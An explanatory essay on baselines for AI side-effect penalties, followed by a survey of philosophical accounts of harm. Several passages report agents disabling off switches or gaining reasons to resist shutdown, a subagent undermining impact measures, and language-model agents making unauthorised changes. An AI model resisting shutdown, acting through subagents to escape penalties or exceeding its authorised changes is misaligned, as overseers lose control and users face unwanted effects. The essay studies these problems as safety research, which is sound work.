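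Researchers can also test for side effects without a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised. For instance, a model might reply to a customer as asked but also comment on a linked internal ticket, which was not on the list. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This method doesn't require predicting what would have happened otherwise, but someone has to list the authorised changes for each task.

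### An AI that was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein take as their baseline a world in which the AI never receives its start signal. They can't compare the two worlds atom by atom, because merely switching the AI on moves some atoms, and the differences spread from there. They are interested in differences that matter, such as whether the AI has escaped human control.

Their solution is to describe the world by millions or billions of broad features, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every feature count as the same. One version of the penalty is

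$$R=\max_w\left|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\right|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of feature values in world $w$, $X$ means that the AI is switched on, and $\neg X$ means that it is not. The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the features.

The features don't have to be important in themselves. An AI that already controlled the world could set them to whatever values it liked, so the list is meant to stop it before it gains that control. Designers hope an AI could not gain that much power without disturbing some of a very large number of unrelated quantities. They have to leave out features too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but they could include the electricity use of the surrounding area if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

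Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents of chance. Suppose an AI serves an undecided voter apricots instead of biscuits, which improves the voter's mood and changes who wins a very close election. If the AI could not have predicted this, its forecast of the election was the same for either breakfast, so the penalty is unaffected.

A harder problem is that useful work makes the world with the AI differ from the world without it. People may talk about what the AI did, and their reaction may affect politics or later AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting for the penalty weight. Designers could lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, and find that the next reduction allows something dangerous. If a chatbot is set up to send a message when the AI stays off, then receiving a message reveals less about whether the AI is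 on. But the AI then has a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the chatbot.

One proposal is to exempt the task's success from the comparison. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. The penalty would compare only worlds in which the chosen stock did best. A random choice does best one time in a thousand, so the baseline is a world with a lucky choice but nothing else unusual. The AI is then not penalized for picking the best stock, but it is still penalized for changing other things. This removes a reason for the AI to offset the effects of its success, provided that the designers can specify in advance what counts as success.

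If the baseline is a world in which the AI's start signal fails, the AI might still start later in that world, because the designers would probably notice the failure and try again.

### Worlds that are sensitive to small changes

Lindner and colleagues note that even a small act can change the weather, which affects broad features such as air pressure. In a chaotic environment, almost anything the agent does leads to a state far from the inaction baseline. A large penalty weight then makes the agent do nothing, while a small one may allow serious harm, because the measure doesn't separate harm from ordinary chaotic change.

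The problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving about, have these effects. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have them, a strong penalty hardly interferes with the agent's normal work.

Better forecasting makes the problem worse. In the election example, the breakfast isn't penalized only because the AI can't foresee its effect. An AI with a much better model of the voter would predict that effect, and the same breakfast would count as a large impact. Limiting the AI's foresight is a poor remedy because the AI needs foresight to avoid real damage. A capable AI might also benefit from changing how it represents the world, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse the features are.

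Wainwright and Eckersley dealt with randomness by comparing distributions. To score an agent, they took 1,000 successive states after its run ended and compared their average pattern with that of 1,000 states from a run without the agent. The method suits their simulation, where patterns soon settle down or keep varying in a stable way. Even so, two samples taken without the agent differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. They recommended the method only for testing, partly because it requires a full simulation of the world.

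The designers also have to choose which features to measure. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A list of large physical features would therefore give the AI the wrong priorities, so here too the designers have to decide what people care about.

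### When doing nothing is dangerous

The inaction baseline is supposed to describe a safe course of events. It usually does for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent does nothing, the car will probably crash. The penalty then compares the agent's driving with a crash, and if it counts every change from the baseline, it discourages the agent from preventing the crash.

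A dangerous baseline can also leave smaller harms unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road, where the car would crash at any point if the agent stopped steering. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while it drives safely. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent that compares each action with idling may even rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive action.

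The obvious fix is to replace inaction with a safe default, such as following the road, but an expert has to design that default for each task, which takes time and isn't always possible. Marklund and colleagues mention a related proposal by Kosoy, which uses as its baseline the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. For a moving car, that baseline makes sense only if the human is ready to drive.

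### What the starting state reveals about people's wishes

The case for the starting-state baseline is stronger than these failures suggest, because people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) builds on this fact. If a room is full of unbroken vases, its owner has probably taken care not to break them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. People must have been avoiding the carpet, so the robot should too.

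Shah and colleagues use the starting state as evidence about what people want, and do not ask the robot to preserve it. Their method considers different sets of preferences that the owner, Alice, might have, and simulates what she would have done before the robot arrived. It then chooses the preferences $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most likely:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \ln p(s_0\mid\theta)$$

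The difference matters in a room with a moving toy train. A robot with a penalty for any departure from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences left it running, because it could infer nothing about what she wanted from the train's position at one moment. This method did not cause interference in this test, although Krakovna and colleagues had expected it to do so in changing environments because it relies on the starting state.

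The inferred preferences can also give the robot a reason to act. In another test, the robot saw apples in a basket near some trees and harvested more, although nobody had given it a task. A relative reachability penalty with the inaction baseline passed the train test but gave the robot no reason to pick apples.

The method failed when a vase stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival gave the robot no evidence of her wishes, so the robot walked through it. Both penalties in the comparison protected this vase, because they don't depend on knowing why it is there. The experiments also assumed that the robot knew how its world worked and that people had chosen the relevant features by hand. The argument is weakest when somebody brings in an agent *because* they dislike the present state, as with the declining lake.

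### A reason to avoid shutdown

An agent is running in its starting state, so using that state as the baseline may give it a reason to keep running. Turner raised a version of this objection in the comments on Vika's (2020) blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, about using the *current* state as the baseline. The agent is on now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would greatly reduce its ability to pursue almost any goal. Attainable utility would count that as a large impact, and the agent could avoid the penalty by resisting shutdown.

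Experiments have given different results on whether the starting-state baseline leads an agent to disable its off switch. None of Krakovna and colleagues' agents with that baseline did so, and they suggest this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the test, found that their starting-state agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. They attribute this to the delay between disabling the switch and the shutdown it prevents, which made the penalty for disabling it too small. The two teams used different kinds of agent, so the baseline alone does not determine whether an agent accepts shutdown.

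## Does moving the baseline forward at every step help?

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the reason for offsetting, because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent that rescued the vase from the conveyor belt loses 1 point a step for as long as the vase stays whole. Under the stepwise baseline, it gets a penalty when it lifts the vase, since idling would have left the vase on the belt. One step later the vase is standing on the floor and will stay there if the agent idles, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it alone and would get another for putting it back.

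Turner and colleagues mention another advantage of moving the baseline: the agent is never penalized for idling. With the other two baselines, an agent can accumulate a penalty while it does nothing. The drawback of moving the baseline is that many small changes, each penalized once, can still add up.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues combined this baseline with the attainable utility measure in a method called *attainable utility preservation*. For each goal $g$ in the auxiliary set $G$, let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the largest discounted total of reward that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only $g$. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the agent's reward is

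$$r(s,a)-\beta\,\frac{\sum_{g\in G}\left|Q_g(s,a)-Q_g(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{g\in G}Q_g(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator turns the penalty into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can't pursue anything after that, so every $Q_g(s,a)$ is 0 and the fraction is 1. If the goal is worth 1 point, the agent nets $1-\beta$ for reaching it, and if $\beta$ is above 1, it never finishes the task.

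The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble anything the designers cared about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together. For instance, wedging a crate into a corner hinders any goal that involves moving the crate.

In their five test worlds, only the agent that combined the stepwise baseline with absolute differences and planning ahead achieved the best outcome in all five. They expected relative reachability to do as well with the same design choices, so the result is better evidence for those choices than for attainable utility itself.

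### Harm that arrives later

A baseline that moves forward also includes harm that the agent has already set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later the vase is falling, and it will keep falling if the agent does nothing. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

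Measuring what the agent could still do is not always enough to fix this. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a switch will turn the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With their usual discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step makes that goal worth 250 points. Idling at the first step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The difference is only 1 point, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. In the corresponding test, their learner that compared only single steps disabled the switch.

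*Inaction rollouts* restore the missing penalty by forecasting what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent makes one forecast from the state its action would produce and another from the state idling would produce, and is penalized for the differences between them. The vase breaks in the first forecast and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go. The planning agent in Turner and colleagues' tests made these forecasts up to the ninth step, and it left the off switch alone.

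The forecasts require a model of the world, and as Naiff and Goel note, they must run long enough to include the delayed effects. A long forecast also gives harmless differences more time to grow, which is a problem in chaotic environments. Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing afterwards. If a robot considers jumping, in the forecast it does nothing to prepare for the landing, so it may be penalized for a fall that would never happen. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is currently following.

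### The open door and the red light

Even with rollouts, an agent can be penalized for a harm that it could still prevent, and then have no reason to prevent it. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The rollout at that moment includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for it. Once the agent is outside, idling would also leave the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline and the agent gets no further penalty for walking away.

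Suppose that a broken vase costs 10 points, that closing the door costs 1 point in lost time, and that with the inaction baseline the agent pays once, at the end of the trip. If only losses count, the totals are:

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | −10 | −11 |
| Inaction | −10 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, both plans lose 10 points for opening the door. The inaction baseline compares the result with a house where the door never opened, so closing the door avoids that loss. If gains are penalized too, the stepwise total for closing the door falls to −21, because saving a vase that was about to break also counts as a change.

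The same reasoning can lead to a much worse outcome. Suppose an agent starts in a stationary car and has to reach the far end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps a constant speed without further action. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, because in the rollout the car drives through the light. From then on the collision is the default, so the agent gains nothing by braking and would arrive later. With the inaction baseline, the car never moved and the pedestrian is safe, so the agent has a reason to brake.

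Changing the penalty weight doesn't help. With a high weight, the agent never sets off, because setting off already incurs the collision penalty. With a low weight, it drives through the light. Stopping at the light is never the best plan, because it incurs every penalty that driving through does and takes longer.

### Good and bad offsetting

Putting the rescued vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task, while closing the door undoes only a means of achieving it. The inaction baseline gives an agent a reason to do both, and the stepwise baseline removes that reason in both cases. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

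For tasks with a clear goal state, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what. The agent could undo any of its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. It could close a door it opened on the way to the store, since the open door doesn't result from reaching the store. The vase's being intact does result from completing the rescue, so the agent could not undo that. But someone has to supply the graph, and the paper leaves open how to extend the idea to tasks without a single goal.

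Naiff and Goel consider a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with idling for the same period. This gives it a reason to clean up after itself within that period, but no reason to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on. An hour would be long enough to deal with the front door, but also long enough for the agent to put the vase back on the belt. The agent would also not be penalized for harm that appeared after the hour.

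### Changing how the task is rewarded

Another option is to keep the inaction baseline and use the task's reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal by Krakovna and colleagues to reward the agent in every state where the task is done, instead of once. If the agent earns 2 points a step for a safe vase and loses 1 for the difference from the baseline, it gains a net point a step by leaving the vase alone. An open door earns nothing, so the agent still has a reason to close it.

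Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the states that earn it. Many tasks also have no finished state. An agent running a chemical plant, for example, earns reward for production as it goes along.

Their remaining objection is that the agent gains a new reason to avoid shutdown. An agent rewarded once for rescuing the vase has nothing more to gain from staying on, but one that earns 2 points for every step the vase is safe would lose those points while off. This is awkward because Turner and colleagues chose their penalty partly to make agents accept shutdown.

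A designer could instead keep the single reward and restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the new baseline is a world where the vase is safe and the agent idles, so putting the vase back would depart from it. On the way to the store, the agent receives no reward until the end of the trip, so the baseline is still the house as the agent found it.

This works only if rewards are rare and mark when something is completed. If the designer adds a small reward for each step towards the store, the baseline restarts just after the door opens, and the agent again has no reason to close it. The agent also needs inaction rollouts at every restart, because otherwise it would never be penalized for harm that had not yet happened when the baseline restarted.

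### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and in their version all states are equally likely to be the goal.

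This reward alone would cause interference, since taking the sushi away from the customer keeps more future tasks possible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as idling, for as long as the real agent has been at work. Both then head for the goal of the future task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. The value of future task $i$ is

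$$V_i(s_T,s'_T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T)\right)}\right]$$

where $s_T$ is the actual state, $s'_T$ is the state that the baseline policy would have produced, and $N_i$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs to reach the goal.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs 5 steps. The value is then about 0.59 whether the real agent needs 2 steps or 5, and it drops to 0.43 if the real agent needs 8. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping the sushi from the customer.

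Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. In such an environment, the extra reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a truncated difference.

Chance makes this harder. If a visitor would knock over a vase on one visit in ten, the agent should let it happen on that visit and avoid being the one to break the vase on the other nine. The agent can't tell from an average over all ten which kind of visit this is, and outside a simulation nobody can replay the same visit without the agent.

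The tests used the sushi and box worlds, a world with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. The figures are the average number of undesired acts per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
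| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network, which estimates how easily the agent can reach any goal from any state, could handle it but still left about one box stuck per episode.

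The choice of baseline made a difference only in the sushi world, the only one where something moves without the agent. None of the worlds contains a delayed effect or a rescued object that the agent could put back. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline policy from the start of the episode instead of from the previous step, but they base this on the door example, not on these results. Their choice also gives the agent a reason, once again, to return the rescued vase to the belt.

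### A more competent default

The no-op is a poor default for driving. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which starts a new comparison from each state along the way.

If the default policy instead keeps to its lane and stops at red lights, the car stops in the rollout after accelerating, so the agent isn't penalized for setting off. If it later drives through the light, it departs from the default and is penalized for the collision. A default policy that closed doors would solve the other example.

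But somebody has to know in advance that doors and traffic lights matter, and impact penalties were meant to spare designers from listing such things. A competent default also changes what the agent is responsible for. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline policy to represent what happens by default, however bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it did not cause. If the default policy would rescue the vase from the belt, an agent that walks past is penalized for the breakage.

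Forecasting with the agent's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, requires no list. If the agent plans to close the door, the forecast shows an intact vase, so opening the door brings no penalty. Once the agent is outside, though, the vase would break if the agent idled, so walking away also brings no penalty and saves the point it would lose by taking time to close the door. An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step would therefore walk away.

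### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of these methods have a track record only in gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to their need for observable states, which advanced agents in open-ended environments don't have.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* avoids this by replacing attainable utilities with scores from other models. Each overseer model scores the available actions, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a default action. One test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which are annotated for 13 kinds of ethical violation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked for problems such as harm and dishonesty.

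| Setting (one game, 10 runs) | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

With the looser target, the penalty cut violations by about two fifths at no cost in reward. The stricter target was expensive.

These games offer no way to do nothing, so the default in each state was the action with the fewest violations, as counted by a language model. Only violations beyond that minimum counted against the agent, so the default was never penalized. The penalty therefore measured how much worse an action was than the best-behaved option, which is closer to a competent default than to a no-op. It also compared actions one step at a time, so a delayed harm added to the penalty only if an overseer anticipated it. The paper warns that controlling a long-run rate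 is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have otherwise mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation. These evaluations often compare the agent's behaviour with what the user asked for. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a scoring system that looks for unrequested effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart. Such effects nearly always make the outcome count as a failure, and they also lower a separate score for the agent's process in proportion to their seriousness.

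*Task Success Is Not Enough* checks every change an agent makes against the authorised list, not just the final result. So an agent that adds an unauthorised comment and then deletes it has made two unauthorised changes. As with the stepwise baseline, the agent gets no credit for cleaning up. The benchmark does have a sensible no-op for ambiguous requests, asking the user a question, but the models made changes without asking in 38.8% of those runs.

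### Paying for other people's reactions

People respond to what an agent does, and the baseline affects whether the agent is penalized for their responses. Suppose a robot moves a vase to a low table, where a child later breaks it. The inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the breakage, because the vase would have stayed out of reach if the robot had done nothing. The stepwise baseline without rollouts penalizes the robot for moving the vase but not for what the child does afterwards.

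An agent penalized for people's reactions has a reason to restrain those people, so the robot might lock the child out of the room. One reply is that restraining people is itself a large departure from the baseline, so the penalty might only encourage the agent to influence people as little as possible. That is plausible for the child, who moves around freely in the baseline world. The reply fails if the agent has deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone. Everyone is dead in that baseline, so whatever people do afterwards differs from it, and the agent cannot match it by leaving them free.

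An agent that isn't penalized for reactions has a reason to act through others. It could persuade a visitor to smash the vase and be penalized only for the conversation. It could also build a *subagent*, a second machine that pursues the same goals. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that, with the stepwise baseline, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure, including the "twenty billion questions" approach. Once the subagent is running, its actions would happen even if the agent idled, so the baseline includes them.

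With the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to measures that don't depend on the agent's own abilities. Attainable utility does depend on them, and Naiff and Goel report that a subagent can get around a penalty on gains in those abilities, because the subagent's power doesn't count as the agent's.

Rollouts would penalize the agent for any reaction it foresaw, including the visitor's, but would also restore its incentive to restrain people. A designer might want to penalize manipulation and exempt free choices. But the vase is equally broken whether the visitor breaks it on a whim after a chance remark or at gunpoint. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to decide which kinds of influence over people are acceptable.

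## What does it mean to leave someone worse off?

Philosophers who define harm also need a baseline, because harming people usually means leaving them worse off than in some other case. The most widely held definition is the *counterfactual comparative account*. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) states that, on this account, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If she would have been worse off without it, it benefits her. "Overall" matters because a rescuer who saves a swimmer's life but breaks her leg harms her in one respect but benefits her overall.

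Like the stepwise inaction baseline, this account removes a single act. But it replaces the act with whatever would have happened otherwise, which need not be inaction.

The account is simple, and it covers earthquakes as well as people's actions. It also explains harms that involve no visible change. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, gives the example of someone who stops a surgeon from curing a blind patient. The patient's sight is unchanged but would have improved. A painless death also harms someone who would otherwise have had good years ahead. The philosopher Matthew Hanser objects that a dead person has no level of well-being to compare, not even zero. Northcott replies that people already make such comparisons when they describe someone as "better off dead".

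### The attacker and the golf clubs

The best-known objection comes from *preemption*, in which one harm prevents another. *Harm* (Hanna 2015) discusses a case by Alastair Norcross in which a man named Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil. Knight has had anger-management training, so he only chokes Phil. Without the training, he would have dismembered him. Phil would have been worse off without the choking, so the account implies that the choking benefits him.

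Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* describes two members of rival gangs who both have orders to kill a politician, Paul. One of them kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise do it. Because Paul would have died anyway, the counterfactual account implies that the killing does not harm him. The account also gives the wrong result for some acts of kindness. Suppose a woman cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that pleased her even more. The counterfactual account implies that the kind words harmed the friend.

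The other standard objection concerns *omission*, the failure to provide a benefit. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin in some versions of the story. The Joker harmed Robin, if only slightly, by changing Batman's mind so that Robin didn't get the clubs. Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too. Hanna adds that the account doesn't turn every missed gift into a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the decision may not leave Robin worse off, because Batman might otherwise have forgotten the idea. Oddly, this means that a friend who nearly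 gives Robin a present can harm him, while a miser who never thinks of him can't.

Hanna handles preemption by distinguishing overall harm from harm in one respect. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack harms him in one respect but not overall, since he would have gained almost nothing by surviving it. This verdict is plausible for the heart attack, and perhaps for Paul, but much less plausible for Phil, because Knight was free to leave him alone.

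Hanna therefore changes the baseline for free acts to what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same fundamental intention. Knight intended to hurt Phil, and without that intention he would have left him in peace. Immerman responds with a case in which Knight is deluded and believes that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight had not intended to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, which would have been worse than choking him. Hanna's baseline again implies that the choking did no harm.

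### A separate baseline for each option

Carlson has an objection that depends less on how people use the word "harm". A player can throw a dart at a board worth $1,000 or another worth $100. A ring around the $1,000 board pays $1,200 but is too thin to hit on purpose, and a complete miss pays nothing. Suppose a player who hits the $1,000 board would otherwise have hit the ring by luck, while a player who hits the $100 board would otherwise have missed.

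- Hitting the $1,000 board leaves the player $200 worse off than otherwise, so it is a harm.
- Hitting the $100 board leaves the player $100 better off than otherwise, so it is a benefit.

Yet the player has no reason to aim for the $100 board. The lake's three plans shared one baseline, but here each option has its own, so the option with the larger improvement can have the worse result.

Carlson considers a stricter definition, under which an act harms someone if any alternative open to the agent would have left that person better off. This ranks the boards correctly, but it would still count the kind words as a harm, because the meal was available. It also covers only acts, so if a coin toss wins someone $1,000 and would have won them $2,000 had it landed the other way, the original account still counts the result as a harm.

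### Testing other baselines

Other accounts change what the comparison is with. The table gives their verdicts on the three cases.

| Baseline | Knight chokes Phil | A gangster kills Paul | Batman keeps the clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Common judgement* | *Harm* | *Harm* | *No harm* |
| What would otherwise have happened | Benefit | No harm | Harm |
| The person's earlier condition | Harm | Harm | No harm |
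| What would have happened if the agent had done nothing | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| A contrast supplied by context | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| The absence of several events together | Benefit | Harm by the group | Harm |
| The alternatives relevant to how the person fares | Harm | No harm | Harm |

**Earlier condition.** This baseline matches the common judgement in all three cases, since Phil was unhurt, Paul was alive and Robin had no clubs. It fails when something other than the act is also changing the person's condition. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* describes a patient whose treatment slows a worsening disease. The patient is worse off than before, as the treated lake was, but the treatment did not harm him.

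Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, avoids this result by counting an event as harming a person if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. The disease, not the treatment, causes the patient's decline. Immerman objects to views of this kind with the example of a man who pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, so that she falls and skins her knee. The push causes her to be worse off than a moment earlier, although it may have saved her life.

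Zhou defines harm in one respect, and the skinned knee fits that definition. Judging overall harm requires a further step, weighing harms against benefits. The benefit that should outweigh the skinned knee is avoiding a crash, but a comparison with the past leaves that benefit out because the crash never happened.

Immerman himself proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Phil would have been better off if Knight had done nothing, so the choking harms him. Batman doesn't harm Robin, even if he gives the clubs to the Joker, because Robin is no worse off than if Batman had done nothing.

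Whether someone is left worse off can depend on the period considered. Suppose Batman gives Robin the clubs and later takes them back. Robin ends up no worse off than if Batman had done nothing throughout, but worse off than if Batman had done nothing after giving him the clubs. Immerman accepts both verdicts, the first for the whole series of acts and the second for the last act. The inaction and stepwise baselines differ in the same way.

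Immerman also has to accept that the gangster does not harm Paul. He defends this with the case of someone who pushes a pedestrian out of the way of one car but accidentally into the path of another, which kills her. She would have died anyway, so the push seems neither to harm nor to benefit her. The gangster's motives are far worse, but they don't increase Paul's loss.

This account is harder to accept in cases of neglect. It implies that an owner who neglects a dog doesn't harm it, because the owner does nothing to it. Immerman replies that the neglect can still be very wrong, because the owner took on a duty to look after the dog.

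The account also needs a definition of "nothing", since people affect each other even by breathing in the same room. Immerman leaves open whether it means doing almost nothing or neither harming nor benefiting anyone, but the second definition would make the account of harm circular.

Northcott argues that a claim about harm always involves a contrast, even if the speaker doesn't mention it. Choking Phil harms him compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with dismembering him. Social and moral norms help determine which contrast people have in mind. If a friend agrees to water someone's plants and lets them die, the friend has harmed the owner. Nobody expected the Queen of England to water the plants, so people don't say that she harmed the owner by not doing so.

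Northcott also doubts that judgements about preemption are stable enough to refute an account. Suppose a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who falls ill from the free drink. The receptionist had plenty of other coupons, so the new guest would have had the drink anyway. Most people deny that returning the coupon harmed the new guest. But they usually agree that a loan shark harms a shopkeeper by breaking his legs just before hired thugs would have done so, although the two cases have the same structure.

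Immerman objects that almost any act is harmful compared with something. Giving a needy person $100 is a harm compared with giving $200, and a gruesome murder is a benefit compared with an even more gruesome one. The choking also still seems harmful when the speaker has just mentioned that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil. Northcott's account explains why people disagree about harm, but it gives them no way to settle which contrast should count when a decision depends on it.

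**Several events together.** Derek Parfit suggested that events can harm someone as a group, and Neil Feit later developed the idea. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) states that a group of events harms a person if and only if it is the smallest group such that the person would have been better off if none of them had happened. Paul would have lived only if neither gangster had been out to kill him, so the killing and the rival's plan harm him together.

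Another of Immerman's cases shows why groups matter. A killer drugs a witness, and his partner then stabs the unconscious man to death. The stabbing would have been much more painful without the drug, and if the witness had not been stabbed, he would have woken in agony and died hours later. Each act therefore leaves him better off than he would have been without it, yet together they kill him. It remains unclear whether each killer harmed him, and how to divide the harm between them.

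Groups don't help with the other two cases. Hanna reports that on Feit's account the choking still benefits Phil. Robin's case is also unchanged, because Batman's change of mind was enough by itself to leave Robin without the clubs.

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme traces the problem to how people describe acts. Choking Phil leaves him better off than he would otherwise have been, but *attacking* him leaves him worse off, because without an attack he would have been left in peace. Both descriptions fit the same act, so an account of harm has to specify which one to use.

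Thieme first asks whether the person's resulting life is close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting. This question divides the possible outcomes into those more similar to the best and those more similar to the worst. An act harms the person if it puts them in the worse group. For Phil, being left alone is in the better group, while choking and dismemberment are in the worse one, so the choking harms him.

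An act can benefit someone even if it isn't the best option. One of Thieme's examples is an investor who could keep a high quality of life, lose a little of it, or lose so much that her life would not be worth living. The small loss leaves her much closer to the best outcome than to the worst, so choosing it benefits her. Thieme accepts that the border between the groups is vague.

Thieme doesn't discuss omissions, but they are a serious problem for this account. The best and worst outcomes always fall into different groups, so if the only possible outcomes are that Robin gets the clubs or doesn't, Batman harms him by keeping them. That holds even if Batman never intended to give them away, so Hanna's reply about the Batmobile doesn't help. Paul's case counts as neutral, because the account covers only one agent's options and Paul dies whichever option the gangster takes.

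### Harm without a comparison

Seana Shiffrin rejects the need for a baseline. As Rabenberg (2015) presents her view in *Harm*, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. It then doesn't matter what Knight would otherwise have done, and lacking golf clubs doesn't clash severely enough with a person's will to count as a harm.

Rabenberg replies that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will, and that a child whose parent orders her out of the mud has a clash of wills with the parent but isn't harmed. A broader version counts any bad condition as a harm. But a brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence harms her, even though average intelligence isn't a bad condition. Rabenberg also imagines a magician who replaces a patient's torn-off arm with a mediocre one. The new arm is in a bad condition, but the magician has helped the patient.

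Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the two approaches, so that a person suffers harm if they are either worse off or badly off. This covers the genius because she is worse off, which again raises the question of what she is worse off *than*.

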